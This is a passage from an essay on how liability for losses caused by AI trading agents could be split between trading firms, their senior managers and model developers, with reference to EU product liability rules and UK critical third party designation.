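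The best objection to firm liability is Mills' worry that firms will treat fines as a cost of doing business. A firm that expects to earn $100 million from an agent and to pay $20 million when the agent fails may accept that cost. Firm liability therefore works better alongside personal accountability for senior managers, who can't pass the penalty on to shareholders so easily. A firm can also pay the fine and then dismiss the operator, so firm liability doesn't guarantee that the operator escapes blame.

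Clear liability could also help avoid human approvals that protect nobody. According to A&O Shearman's account, Mills argued that a firm would probably demand human confirmation at each step if it could not tell who would bear a loss caused by a customer's AI agent. The purpose of those confirmations would be to settle who pays. Mills was writing about consumers, but a broker that receives orders from a client's trading agent would have the same motive.

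Developers' liability is harder to settle. They know the model best, and only they can fix some of its faults. If they never pay for trading losses, they have less reason to look for those faults. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, so they would do little for a trading firm that lost money.

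A developer would object that it can't foresee every use of a general model. The trading firm chose the goal, supplied the data, connected the agent to the market and decided how much money it could risk. A developer liable for all the losses would refuse to sell to traders or charge them a great deal. Yadav's point about contagion also applies to developers, because a small error could cause more damage than they could pay for.

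The developer's liability should probably be narrower than the firm's. It would be fair to hold a developer responsible for hiding a known defect, changing a model without telling the firms that rely on it, or selling a stop control that does not work. A trading firm can negotiate such terms, but a small firm buying from one of the largest AI companies may have to accept the contract it is given. The Treasury can designate important technology suppliers as critical third parties, which brings them under financial regulators' oversight. It told the MPs that it expected to make its first decisions in 2026. Designation is aimed at risks to the whole financial system, such as an outage at a supplier that many banks share, and would not decide who pays when one firm's agent buys the wrong shares.
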